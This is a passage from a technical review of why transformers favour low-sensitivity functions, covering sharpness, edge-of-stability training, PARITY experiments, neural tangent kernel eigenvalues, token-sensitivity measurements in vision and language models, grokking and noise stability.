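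*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* reports that once Adam is near a set of minima, it drifts toward flatter regions, but it reduces a different kind of sharpness than stochastic gradient descent does. A solution that is flat by Adam's measure is not necessarily flat by the average-direction measure in Hahn and Rofin's theorem.

Adam can also favor sharper regions. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, approximate an optimizer that remembers past gradients by one that doesn't, plus terms that correct for the difference. For gradient descent with momentum, these terms penalize large gradients and disagreement between the gradients of different examples, both of which they treat as signs of sharpness. For Adam with large batches, remembering the typical gradient size for longer strengthens a pull toward sharp regions, but with small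 batches the same change can counteract that pull. Whether gradient training prefers flat minima can therefore depend on the optimizer and its settings.

### Transformers at the edge of stability

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At each of over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and simulated further training on it at various learning rates. Training is at the edge of stability if the simulation diverges at a learning rate only slightly above the one in use.

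This was the case at many checkpoints, but not in all conditions. After the early phase of training, simulations with batches below a certain size stayed stable at every learning rate tested. Training also left the edge of stability when the learning rate decayed, and did not return after a large enough drop. Language-model training usually ends with such a decay, so the ceiling on curvature may not constrain the final weights.

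The models also always had some negative curvature, meaning directions in which the loss bends downward. Cai and colleagues corrected for it in their simulations, because otherwise the quadratic approximation diverges at any learning rate. The models had therefore not settled in a minimum, which complicates explanations that compare flat minima with sharp ones. Cai and colleagues did not measure sensitivity.

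### What happens when a transformer learns PARITY

Hahn and Rofin tracked transformers learning PARITY on 25-bit strings and averaged the 39 runs that converged. Sharpness rose steeply just as the loss fell to zero, and the blowup made a small, abrupt jump. Training can therefore enter a sharp region when the loss is lower there.

After the jump, sharpness declined and then levelled off well above zero. Even in runs of 100,000 steps, ten times the usual length, it stayed much higher than the sharpness that networks quickly reach on low-sensitivity functions. The decline would be expected if training favoured flatter weights among those that compute PARITY. The levelling off suggests either that no much flatter solution exists at this input length or that the bias towards flatter weights was too weak for training to find one.

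Hahn and Rofin found no significant effect of weight decay on sharpness. With weight decay, the parameter norm fell once the network had learned the task, and the blowup grew exponentially to compensate. In the longest runs, however, networks trained without weight decay ended up somewhat flatter. Their larger weights may explain this, because the noise used to measure sharpness has a fixed size.

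Training also avoids some needlessly sharp solutions. Lintilhac and Shaikh built transformers by hand to compute weighted sums of parities of one to five bits and compared them with transformers trained on the same functions. The trained transformers' total curvature and parameter norm were each about a hundredth as large, which makes their assumption of a low-sharpness learner plausible for these functions. But because both kinds of transformer computed the same functions, the comparison can't show whether flatness influences which function a network learns. Lintilhac and Shaikh also report that functions with five-bit parities were the hardest they could get to converge and took many times longer than simpler ones.

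### What transformers infer from part of a random function

When the training data leave some strings unlabelled, more than one function fits the data. Hahn and Rofin tested which kind of function transformers learn in this case, using random Boolean functions on 10 bits, which assign a random label to each of the 1,024 strings. They trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the strings and used it to label all of them. The learned functions were less sensitive than the originals, and smaller training sets led to lower sensitivity.

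The drop in sensitivity with fewer training strings does not by itself require a preference for flatness or anything specific to transformers. A learner that memorized the training strings and answered +1 everywhere else would show the same trend, because it would have fewer random labels to reproduce. Its average sensitivity would be about 1.2 with 128 training strings, 2.2 with 256 and 3.75 with 512, compared with 5 for a typical random function.

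To compare sharpness, Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, some with the original function's labels and others with labels produced by the first transformer. The networks trained on the first transformer's labels reached flatter minima. The results were averaged over 10 random functions, 10 training sets of each size per function, and 5 new networks for each inferred function.

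The function that the first network learned does have flatter solutions, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is correlational. The function is also less sensitive, depends on smaller groups of bits, and may take up more of parameter space. The network learned it from partial data, which suggests that it is easy for transformers to learn. Any of these properties could explain why training produced this function. The experiment did not vary flatness while keeping the others fixed, for instance by adding a sharpness penalty to the first network's loss. It also measured sharpness in new networks trained on two to eight times as many labels, not in the first network.

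### Tests in which two solutions fit equally well

Vasudeva and colleagues built a dataset in which a one-layer attention model could predict the label perfectly from either of two clues. Each label has its own "sparse" token and a larger set of "frequent" tokens. Each example contains at least one copy of its label's sparse token, along with frequent tokens from both labels, the majority from the correct one. The model can look for the sparse token or take a majority vote among the frequent tokens.

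They compared two versions of the dataset and measured sensitivity by replacing one token at a time with a random one:

| Copies of the sparse token | Vote among frequent tokens | Sensitivity using the sparse token | Sensitivity using the vote | Clue the model used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 2 | 0 | 0.288 | Sparse token |
| 1 | 12 to 5 | 0.034 | 0 | Vote |

In the first version, the sparse token appears three times, so replacing one copy still leaves two, while a single replacement can flip the 3-to-2 vote among the other tokens. In the second version, the sparse token appears only once, so a single replacement can remove it but cannot overturn the 12-to-5 vote. To find out which clue the model had learned, Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the sparse tokens in the test examples for those of the opposite label. Accuracy fell to 0 in the first version and stayed high in the second. The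 model had learned the less sensitive solution both times, even when that meant relying on more tokens, which rules out a simple preference for using few tokens.

The test cannot separate a preference for low sensitivity from a preference for whatever is learned fastest, because in both versions the less sensitive clue also has the stronger initial signal. The model started with small weights, so its attention was nearly uniform, and the first training steps depended mainly on how often each token occurs with each label. Adding up the squared differences in average counts gives an estimate of each clue's strength at this stage. In the first version, the sparse token scores $3^2=9$, while the vote, with a margin of 1 spread over 16 possible tokens, scores $1^2/16\approx0.06$. In the second version, the sparse token scores 1, and the vote, with a margin of 7 over 20 tokens, scores $7^2/20=2.45$.

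Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, trained a network on noisy bitstrings with correct labels. They computed each label from a clean string and then flipped each bit with some probability. The best predictor for noisy strings is usually less sensitive than the function that produced the labels, so the network could learn either one. For a random function on $n$ bits, with $n$ large, 20% noise lowers the average sensitivity of the best predictor from $0.5n$ to about $0.34n$.

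To isolate the effect of sensitivity, they looked for a "trap", a case in which the two functions have nearly the same error on noisy strings but different sensitivities. In the case they chose, the label depends on 8 of 14 bits. It is 1 if exactly three or four of these are ones, and otherwise 0. With 20% noise, the best predictor also answers 1 when it sees two ones. A direct calculation gives the following values:

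| Function | Average sensitivity | Error on noisy strings |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 3.5 | 38.0% |
| Best predictor for noisy strings | 2.6 | 37.6% |

Peters and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 10,000 noisy strings. A gap of 0.4 percentage points between the two functions is barely detectable in a sample this size, so the data alone hardly favoured either one. The transformers approached the less sensitive function, while the LSTMs learned neither and mostly memorized the training strings.

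They then added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity. When the term's strength was within a narrow range, the transformers learned the true function, so their size and architecture were not what had stopped them before. Unlike the random-function test, this experiment manipulates sensitivity directly. But it doesn't manipulate sharpness, so it doesn't show why transformers lean toward low sensitivity. The trap was also, by construction, the best predictor on noisy data by a small margin, so minimizing the loss already led toward it.

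Low sensitivity did not prevent transformers from learning the right function when there was no simpler alternative in the data. For parities, and for MAJORITY on an odd number of bits, the true function is also the best predictor on noisy strings. Transformers trained on noisy strings learned the parity of 4 out of 20 bits more often than LSTMs did. On sparse majorities of three or five bits, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels.

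### An explanation from learning speed

A preference for low sensitivity can also arise without any difference in sharpness. When a network is extremely wide and its weights barely move during training, it behaves like a linear model. A fixed function of two inputs, the neural tangent kernel, then determines how much a training step on one string changes the output on another. Vasudeva and colleagues studied this kernel for transformers with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. They proved that each parity $\chi_P$ is an eigenfunction of the kernel, with an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ that depends only on the number of bits $k$ in $P$. The eigenvalues satisfy

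$$\lambda_0\ge\lambda_2\ge\lambda_4\ge\dots\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda_1\ge\lambda_3\ge\lambda_5\ge\dots$$

If such a network trains on all strings with squared error, each step multiplies the remaining error in a $k$-bit parity by $1-\eta\lambda_k$, the same expression as in the stability condition. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the error remains if $\eta\lambda_k=0.1$, and 95% if $\eta\lambda_k=0.001$. The network therefore tends to learn parities of few bits first. If several functions fit the training data, the network also puts more weight on the parities with large eigenvalues.

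The ordering implies that PARITY is very slow to learn in this setting. If we scale the kernel so that the eigenvalues of all parities add up to 1, $\lambda_{10}$ is at most 1/184,756, because a 20-bit string has 184,756 parities of 10 bits. Since 10 and 20 are both even, $\lambda_{20}$ cannot be larger. With a step size of 1, each step removes at most about 0.0005% of the error on 20-bit PARITY.

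Flatness cannot explain why the network learns low-sensitivity functions more readily here. In a linear model with squared error, the curvature of the loss depends on the inputs and not on the labels, so the minima for PARITY are exactly as sharp as those for FIRST.

However, the ordering is weak because it allows ties and does not compare even sizes with odd ones, so the kernel could favour three-bit parities over two-bit ones. Ordinary transformers also don't stay in this regime. By the same count, a 4-bit parity in a 40-bit string has an eigenvalue of at most 1/91,390, but Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers learn such parities well. They can do so because training can focus their attention on the four relevant bits, while the kernel treats all positions alike.

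The proof also covers a second kernel, the conjugate kernel, which describes the outputs of very wide networks with random weights. Its eigenvalues have the same ordering as those of the first kernel. So the parities that contribute most to a random network's output are, broadly, the ones that networks learn fastest in training.

Abbe and colleagues proposed that networks prefer functions without parities of many bits. This minimum-degree bias leads to similar predictions. For example, if the first bit is +1 in every training string, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ fit equally well, and the proposal predicts that the network learns $x_2$. Hahn and Rofin note that Abbe and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, but for transformers had only experiments on three functions.

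Choosing the function of minimum degree and choosing the one with low average sensitivity usually give the same result, but they can differ. For example, a function with 99% of its squared weight on single bits and 1% on a 10-bit parity has an average sensitivity of $0.99+0.1=1.09$, while a function made up entirely of two-bit parities has an average sensitivity of 2. The minimum-degree rule selects the two-bit function because it contains no large parity, whereas a rule based on low average sensitivity selects the other. Training transformers on a task where both functions fit the training data would show which rule describes them better.

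### How the amount of data affects speed

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) found large effects of learning speed in ordinary transformers. A small GPT-style transformer had to compute the parity of half the bits in a string of $d$ bits, without being told which half. It trained for 10,000 steps, either on a fixed set of repeated strings or on new strings at every step.

With 8,000 training strings, the transformer reliably learned the task up to $d=16$, but with new strings at every step, it failed from $d=12$ onward. With 80,000 strings at $d=18$, its training accuracy was only 50.6%, so it had failed to learn anything within the budget rather than overfitted. Giving larger datasets proportionally more steps helped, and with 240,000 strings the transformer learned the task up to $d=20$. But at $d=22$, training accuracy was 90% with 24,000 strings and only 77% with 240,000, despite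 ten times as many steps.

The sharpness of the final solution cannot explain these differences. A set of weights that computes a 16-bit parity has the same sharpness over all strings whether the network trained on 8,000 repeated strings or on new ones. The choice of training strings affects how quickly training finds such weights. Hahn and Rofin also trained on new strings at every step, so part of the difficulty they observed on PARITY may come from slow optimization rather than the sharpness of the solutions.

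Paren also trained on noisy labels, flipping between 10% and 40% of them. Transformers performed better than MLPs with noise but worse on long parities. This fits a preference for simple rules over memorized exceptions. However, the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and, unlike the MLPs, used dropout and weight decay. Both discourage memorization, so the difference may not be due to the architecture alone.

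### Telling the explanations apart

Many of the observations fit all three explanations. Kövér and colleagues, for instance, observed that the low sensitivity of random transformers persists after training. This would happen if training stayed close to its starting point, if it learned simple functions first, or if it moved toward flat regions. The explanations do make different predictions about what happens when one changes the conditions of training:

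| Change | If flatness selects | If initialization selects | If speed selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a penalty on sharpness, starting from the same weights | Sensitivity falls | Little change | Little change, unless the penalty alters the order of learning |
| Continue training long after the data fit | Sensitivity keeps falling | Little change | Little change |
| Start from weights that compute more sensitive functions | Final sensitivity changes little if training is long enough | Final sensitivity rises | Final sensitivity rises only if the order of learning changes |

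Existing experiments cover parts of this table. Teney and colleagues' results with different activation functions (see the previous section) are evidence for initialization, but they come mostly from MLPs, and changing the activation function also changes the order of learning. Paren's comparison of repeated and new strings gives the clearest evidence for speed, because the target function and initialization were the same. However, it addresses whether a transformer learns a sensitive function at all, not which function it learns when several fit the data.

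The most specific evidence for a role of flatness is that sharpness declines after a transformer has learned PARITY. Initialization and speed give no reason to expect this decline, but it occurs among solutions that all compute the same function. A similar decline in sensitivity after the model has fit the training data would be stronger evidence. Grokking, in which test accuracy improves long after training accuracy, is a natural place to look for it. The experiments so far show that training often produces the less sensitive of two functions, but not that it does so because that function is flatter.

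## Sensitivity measured in vision and language transformers

Vasudeva and colleagues measured a transformer's sensitivity during grokking and compared trained transformers with other architectures on images and text. In both cases, they added noise to single tokens instead of flipping bits.

### Adding noise to one token

In a vision transformer (ViT), the noise goes into one image patch. In a language transformer, it goes into one token's embedding, the vector that the model has learned for that token. Let $X$ be an input with $T$ tokens, and let $X^{(t)}$ be the same input after Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ has changed every coordinate of token $t$. Token sensitivity is

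$$S=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr\big[\text{the prediction on }X^{(t)}\text{ differs from the prediction on }X\big],$$

where the probability is over training examples and noise. A value of 0.05 means that perturbing a random token changes the prediction 5% of the time. Dividing by $T$ puts the measure on the same scale as Bhattamishra and colleagues' version for bitstrings.

Replacing a token with a random one would be closer to flipping a bit, and Vasudeva and colleagues did this in their synthetic dataset with two clues. For real images and text they used noise instead, because a random patch or word can be very different from the original, and sensitivity is meant to measure the effect of local changes. The variance of the noise controls how much the token changes.

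They measured sensitivity on training data to learn which functions a network prefers among those that fit this data. On test data, differences in how well the networks generalize would also affect the result. For text, they repeated the measurement on validation data and got similar results.

### Image classifiers

Vasudeva and colleagues compared two ViTs with two convolutional networks (CNNs) on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. A CNN computes each feature from a small neighbourhood of pixels. The comparison also included ConvMixer, which divides the image into patches but processes them with convolutions. All five networks reached similar training accuracy.

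| Network | Type | Token sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CNN | 0.3673 |
| ConvMixer | Convolutions on patches | 0.0829 |
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 0.0827 |
| ViT-small | Transformer | 0.0050 |
| ViT-simple | Transformer | 0.0014 |

Perturbing a patch changed ResNet-18's prediction about one time in 12 and ViT-small's one time in 200. Among the convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 was more than four times as sensitive as ResNet-18. Among the vision transformers, ViT-small was more than three times as sensitive as ViT-simple.

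Working with patches is not enough to explain why ViTs have low sensitivity. ConvMixer also works with patches, but its sensitivity is almost the same as ResNet-18's. This doesn't show that attention is responsible, since ConvMixer differs from a ViT in other ways, including its use of convolutions in place of an MLP.

Changing the depth or number of attention heads of ViT-small hardly affected its low sensitivity. Vasudeva and colleagues trained all networks in the main comparison with stochastic gradient descent, so that the choice of optimizer would not affect the comparison. Training ViT-small with Adam instead gave only slightly higher sensitivity.

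Transformers were also less sensitive on other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing, a ViT scored 0.0098, a CNN scored 0.0453, and two MLPs scored 0.0559 and 0.0505. On photographs of house numbers, ViT-small scored 0.0147 and ResNet-18 scored 0.0516.

The gap was smallest on ImageNet, where Vasudeva and colleagues compared two large pretrained models with similar accuracy. The transformer ViT-L/16 had a sensitivity of 0.0191, and the convolutional ConvNeXt had a sensitivity of 0.0342. They conclude that the findings on small networks also hold for large pretrained ones. However, they compared only one pair of models, and pretrained models can differ in their training data and data augmentation as well as their architecture. Some augmentation methods overwrite part of each training image, which trains a network to tolerate damaged patches. The difference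 of less than a factor of two could therefore come from the training recipes, or the recipes could have reduced a larger difference between the architectures.

### Text classifiers

For text, Vasudeva and colleagues compared an LSTM with RoBERTa, a transformer encoder, training both from scratch with the same number of layers. The task was to classify whether two pieces of text mean the same thing, using sentences from news articles (MRPC) and questions from the website Quora (QQP).

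| Network | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa with softmax attention | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa with ReLU attention | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The LSTM was 75 times as sensitive as the standard RoBERTa on MRPC but only three times on QQP. Very low values need to be read together with accuracy, because a classifier that always gives the same answer has a token sensitivity of zero. About two thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that always answered "paraphrase" would be right about two thirds of the time.

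The LSTMs were more sensitive even before training. This agrees with Bhattamishra and colleagues' measurements on bitstrings, and suggests that at least part of the difference comes from the architecture's initial bias. RoBERTa models of other depths and GPT-2, a transformer decoder, gave similar results to the main RoBERTa model.

ReLU attention replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that ReLU attention lowers sensitivity because softmax encourages a network to concentrate on a few tokens, so changing one of them affects the output more. This explanation fits their synthetic example in which a single token carried the decisive information, but they did not test the explanation on these models.

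The networks also differed in which tokens they were sensitive to. LSTMs were more sensitive to later tokens, which they have processed most recently. RoBERTa's sensitivity was fairly even across positions, except for peaks at the special token that starts each sequence. This token gathers information from the whole text for classification, so noise there can disrupt all of that information. The peaks were smaller with ReLU attention.

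### Sensitivity during grokking

In the grokking experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They measured sensitivity by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the numbers' embeddings. The network fit the training data by about epoch 500, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 9,800. Sensitivity began to fall smoothly around epoch 3,000, long before test accuracy began to improve, while the parameter norm stayed flat from epoch 3,000 to epoch 9,800.

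Sensitivity briefly rose again after test accuracy had improved. Transformers learn to solve this task by representing numbers with periodic functions, and Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that the first version of this solution is less robust to noise than the later one.

Sensitivity kept falling after the network had fit its training data, as it should if training selects flat solutions. But Vasudeva and colleagues did not track sharpness in this experiment. The network could also have been slowly learning the general solution alongside a memorized one, which would lower sensitivity without any preference for flatness.

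Sensitivity is low in this task because it is measured by adding noise, not by replacing the numbers. Replacing either number always changes the correct sum, so a network that has learned the task perfectly is as sensitive to replacement as PARITY is to bit flips. Small noise leaves the number identifiable, so the network can learn to ignore the noise. The experiment therefore shows that the network's predictions became more stable around each embedding, not that the network learned a function with low Boolean sensitivity.

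### The size and spread of the noise

The noise in the main text experiments was much larger than in the grokking experiment. Vasudeva and colleagues layer-normalized the embeddings before adding noise, which gives their coordinates a variance of about 1, and then added noise with a variance of 15. The expected cosine similarity between the original embedding and the perturbed one is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}},$$

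or 0.25 for $\sigma^2=15$. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated, so this noise is closer to replacing the token than to nudging it. A repetition on QQP with a variance of 4, where the similarity is about 0.45, led to similar conclusions.

Normalizing the embeddings also keeps differences in their scale from distorting the comparison. If one network's embeddings are ten times as large as another's, the same noise disturbs it ten times less in relative terms. Whether to measure changes in relative or absolute terms is open to debate. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025), which studies how input perturbations affect language models' reasoning, argues for measuring absolute changes in the output, because a large enough shift in a model's scores changes the option it picks, however small the shift is in relative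 terms. This makes sense for judging a single model, but comparing architectures also requires that the noise disturb each one's input equally.

How large a given noise variance is relative to the signal in an image depends on how the pixels are scaled. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so noise with a variance of 1 is about four times as large as the signal. If the pixels are first rescaled to unit variance, the noise and the signal are equally large. Vasudeva and colleagues used a variance of 1 for CIFAR-10, 5 for Fashion-MNIST and 15 for ImageNet, so the gaps on different datasets are not directly comparable.

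On CIFAR-10, the ViTs were less sensitive at every noise level, and the gap widened as the noise grew. Normalization may be part of the reason. A ViT applies layer normalization to each patch's vector separately, so extreme noise in one patch can't pass an extremely large vector to the others. ResNet, DenseNet and ConvMixer use batch normalization, which multiplies by fixed factors after training, so larger noise leads to larger activations. ConvNeXt uses layer normalization and had the smallest gap to the ViT, although many other things differed in that comparison. If this explanation is right, layer normalization reduces sensitivity here by shrinking large disturbances, while in the theory for bitstrings it raises sensitivity by amplifying small ones. Training the same CNN with each kind of normalization would test the explanation.

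The gap also shrinks when the noise covers the whole input. Vasudeva and colleagues lowered the variance for this test so that the transformers' values would be similar to those with noise on one token:

| Dataset and network | Noise on one token | Noise on the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.0827 | 0.0172 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-small | 0.0050 | 0.0082 |
| QQP, LSTM | 0.09 | 0.11 |
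| QQP, RoBERTa | 0.03 | 0.05 |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 is about 17 times as sensitive as ViT-small to noise on one patch (token-wise noise) but only about twice as sensitive to noise on the whole image. Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to token-wise noise is the better measure because it separates the architectures more clearly. That is a good reason to use it to tell architectures apart, but it doesn't show that it measures simplicity better.

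The two kinds of noise differ mainly in how concentrated they are. If each patch is 4 by 4 pixels with three colour channels, it has 48 values, so noise with a variance of 1 on one patch has an expected squared length of 48. Noise with a variance of 0.025 on all 3,072 values of the image has an expected squared length of about 77. Although the patch noise is smaller overall, ResNet-18 changed its prediction nearly five times as often under it as under the whole-image noise, while ViT-small changed its prediction less often. The large gap on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to reflect ViTs' tolerance of severe local damage more than a general stability to noise.

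### Prediction margins

Token sensitivity counts changed predictions, so it depends on both how far the output moves and the margin, which is the output's initial distance from the decision boundary. Two networks whose outputs respond equally strongly to noise can have very different token sensitivities if one has larger margins, and their margins can differ even when their training accuracy is the same.

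A simple model shows how strongly token sensitivity can depend on margin. Suppose noise shifts the output by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $s$, and every example has margin $m$. A prediction changes when the shift exceeds $m$ in the wrong direction. To match the token sensitivities measured on CIFAR-10, $m/s$ would have to be about 1.39 for ResNet-18 and 2.58 for ViT-small, so a less than twofold difference in $m/s$ produces a 17-fold difference in token sensitivity. Real margins vary between examples, but the ratio between two token sensitivities can still greatly exaggerate the difference between the underlying networks.

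Growing margins could also explain why sensitivity falls during grokking. If the network's margins on the training examples grew after it had fit them, fewer predictions would change even if its outputs moved as much as before. Measuring the change in the output relative to the margin would distinguish these cases.

Sensitivity measured by changes in probability, rather than changes in prediction, has no sharp threshold but still depends on the model's confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) notes that a small change in a language model's internal state changes its output probabilities by an amount that depends on their current values. With two possible outputs, for example, the probability $p$ changes at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. The model therefore looks about 25 times less sensitive at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.5$, even if its internal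 state moves by the same amount.

### Noise stability as an alternative

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) propose an alternative to average sensitivity as a measure of simplicity. They argue that average sensitivity does not extend naturally to real-valued inputs and fails to capture how strongly language models depend on a few tokens.

To address the second objection, they measured the influence of each token in pretrained GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B on sequences of 256 tokens. They used geometric influence, the average size of the output's derivative with respect to an input. Every token had some influence, but only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential.

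Haris and colleagues contrast this number with a limit of 1,024 tokens, which they derive from a theorem about functions with low average sensitivity. This comparison means little, because at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total influence. The measurement does show strong concentration, since even five such tokens would account for at least half of all influence. This differs from the fairly even pattern that Vasudeva and colleagues found in RoBERTa. Vasudeva and colleagues trained small classifiers from scratch and counted changed predictions instead of measuring derivatives, so both results can be correct.

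Noise stability compares a function's output on an input with its output on a copy in which noise has affected every position. For Gaussian inputs, Haris and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\,f(Y)\big],\qquad Y=\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $X$ and $Z$ are independent and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between each coordinate of $X$ and its noisy copy. On bitstrings, the equivalent is to keep each bit with probability $\rho$ and otherwise replace it with a random one. In terms of the expansion into parities, this gives

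$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\sum_P \rho^{|P|}\lambda_P^2 .$$

Parities of many bits contribute almost nothing to noise stability. At $\rho=0.9$ and 101 bits, noise stability is 0.9 for FIRST, about 0.7 for MAJORITY and about 0.00002 for PARITY.

The slope of noise stability at $\rho=1$ is $\sum_P|P|\lambda_P^2$, which is the average sensitivity. Average sensitivity therefore describes how a function responds to very small amounts of noise, while noise stability covers any amount.

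This also means that noise stability can't detect the concentration on a few tokens that motivated it. Average sensitivity and noise stability depend only on how much squared weight a function has on parities of each size, not on which bits those parities contain. FIRST uses one bit, while the sum of all $n$ bits divided by $\sqrt n$ uses every bit equally, yet both functions have an average sensitivity of 1 and a noise stability of $\rho$. Telling them apart requires the influence of each bit separately.

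Noise stability gives tighter limits than average sensitivity on how much a function depends on many inputs jointly. If a function's noise stability is at least $1-\delta$ times its total squared weight, the share of that weight on terms of degree $k$ or more is at most $\delta/(1-\rho^k)$. For $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, at most about 1.3% can be on terms of degree 15 or more. Haris and colleagues found that using noise stability instead of average sensitivity lowered the limit for terms of about this degree or higher in four pretrained models, from 0.19 to 0.02 for RoBERTa, from 0.04 to 0.02 for BERT, from 0.043 to 0.016 for Gemma and from 0.003 to 0.0005 for GPT-2. These are upper limits, so they don't show how much weight the models have on such terms.

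### How noise spreads through the layers

Haris and colleagues also analyzed how the similarity between an input and its noisy copy changes as both pass through a network. For a single rectified linear unit with standard Gaussian inputs of correlation $\rho$, the expected product of the two outputs is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)\Big).$$

At $\rho=0.5$ this is about 0.30. They describe this as dampening, but part of the drop occurs because the unit shrinks its outputs by setting negative values to zero. Even two identical inputs give only 0.5. Relative to that maximum, the value at $\rho=0.5$ is 0.61, so after adjusting for size, the outputs are more alike than the inputs.

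For attention, they considered very wide vectors with random entries. If the product of the query and key matrices is the identity, each position's score with itself far exceeds its other scores. Every position then attends only to itself, and attention preserves the correlation up to a constant factor. If the product is a random matrix, each position attends to one arbitrary position. When noise changes which position that is, the outputs with and without noise are uncorrelated. The noise stability is therefore $\rho$ times the probability that the attended position stays the same.

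These results are harder to combine over many layers. For a deep MLP, repeatedly applying an approximate version of the one-layer formula predicts that noise stability settles near $2/(3\pi)\approx0.21$, and in simulations it did level off above zero. For transformers with small value matrices, the same method predicts a positive limit, but the measured noise stability fell to zero because each layer shrank its output. Haris and colleagues also derived more general upper and lower bounds, but these contain a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the key and query matrices, as Hahn and Rofin's constant $C$ does.

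The analysis leaves out residual connections and layer normalization, so it can't show how noise spreads in the networks that Hahn and Rofin's theory describes.

### Training with a stability term

Haris and colleagues also used noise stability as a regularizer, an extra term in the loss. At each step, they copy the training input, keeping each token with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and otherwise replacing it with a random token. The term lowers the loss more when the model's predicted class probabilities for the original and the copy have a larger dot product. This requires one additional forward pass per step.

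They compared training with and without the regularizer on three tasks:

| Task | Effect of the regularizer |
|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | Generalizes after about 3,300 iterations instead of 4,500 |
| Parity of 2 or 3 bits, with noisy labels | About 35% faster |
| Predicting the next token in Wikipedia text | Reaches 70% accuracy after about 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000 |

Haris and colleagues report speed-ups of 36% for addition and 75% for text, but the first figure is an increase in speed and the second is a reduction in iterations. The regularizer reduced iterations by 27% for addition and 75% for text, which makes training about 1.4 and 4 times as fast.

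The models were very small. The text model had four layers, 30-dimensional vectors, a vocabulary of 500 tokens and 1,000 training examples of 20 tokens each. Haris and colleagues note that getting the best performance on this task required a thorough search over regularizer settings. A fair comparison would tune the unregularized model, including its weight decay, just as thoroughly.

It is not clear why the regularizer helps. The addition task uses $\rho=0.25$, so each number has about a 63% chance of staying the same. Both numbers stay the same in only about 40% of the copies, and in nearly all the others the correct answer is different. The regularizer still rewards the model for giving the same answer, so it works against learning the correct function. It may help partly by encouraging confident predictions. With 113 classes, the product is 1/113 if the model assigns every answer equal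 probability and 1 if it puts all its probability on the same answer both times.

Without the regularizer, noise stability can fall during successful training. Haris and colleagues found that transformers trained on noisy sparse parities had high noise stability at random initialization, which then dropped toward the target function's value, $\rho^k$ for a parity of $k$ bits. The drop began before the validation loss improved. In Vasudeva and colleagues' addition task, sensitivity fell before the model generalized, so the model became more stable. Both measures can show progress that is not visible in test accuracy, but the direction of the change depends on the task, the starting point and the kind of perturbation.

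### Measurements on large language models

Recent work on large language models mostly uses sensitivity to study individual inputs and outputs, and avoids some of the problems with counting changed predictions. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines sensitivity as the expected difference between a model's output distributions before and after a meaning-preserving change, such as a paraphrase or a minor typo. This definition doesn't count a model as sensitive for changing its answer when it should, which can happen when words are replaced at random.

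*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) replaces one token at a time with its nearest neighbour in embedding space, which keeps the change local without adding artificial noise. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the method compares distributions of answers. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses derivatives to find the largest effect that a tiny change to one token's embedding can have on a chosen aspect of the model's final internal state.

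*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to all token embeddings at once and measures how much the probability of each generated token varies. High variation indicates that the prediction depends strongly on the preceding text. This measure is close to noise stability, but it gives a separate value for each step of an answer, which helps locate the steps where a model is uncertain.

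*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares two whole generated texts by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other and dividing by the length of the longer text. A single changed token early on can change the rest of the text, so this measure can be high even if nearly every individual prediction is stable.

These measures show where a model is sensitive, but the claim of a low-sensitivity bias is about transformers compared with other architectures. Testing that claim at this scale would require a large transformer and a large recurrent model trained on the same text to similar loss. The noise would need to be scaled to each model's embeddings, and the results reported at matched confidence.

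## Low sensitivity and robustness to corrupted and adversarial inputs

A function that rarely changes its output when one bit flips should also be fairly stable when random noise changes several bits at once. For functions on bitstrings, the expansion into parities gives a bound on this stability.

Suppose noise keeps each bit of $x$ with probability $\rho$ and otherwise redraws it at random, which gives a string $y$. For a function with outputs ±1, noise stability is 1 minus twice the probability that the output changes, so its formula from the previous section gives

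$$\Pr[f(x)\ne f(y)]=\tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_P\rho^{|P|}\lambda_P^2\Big).$$

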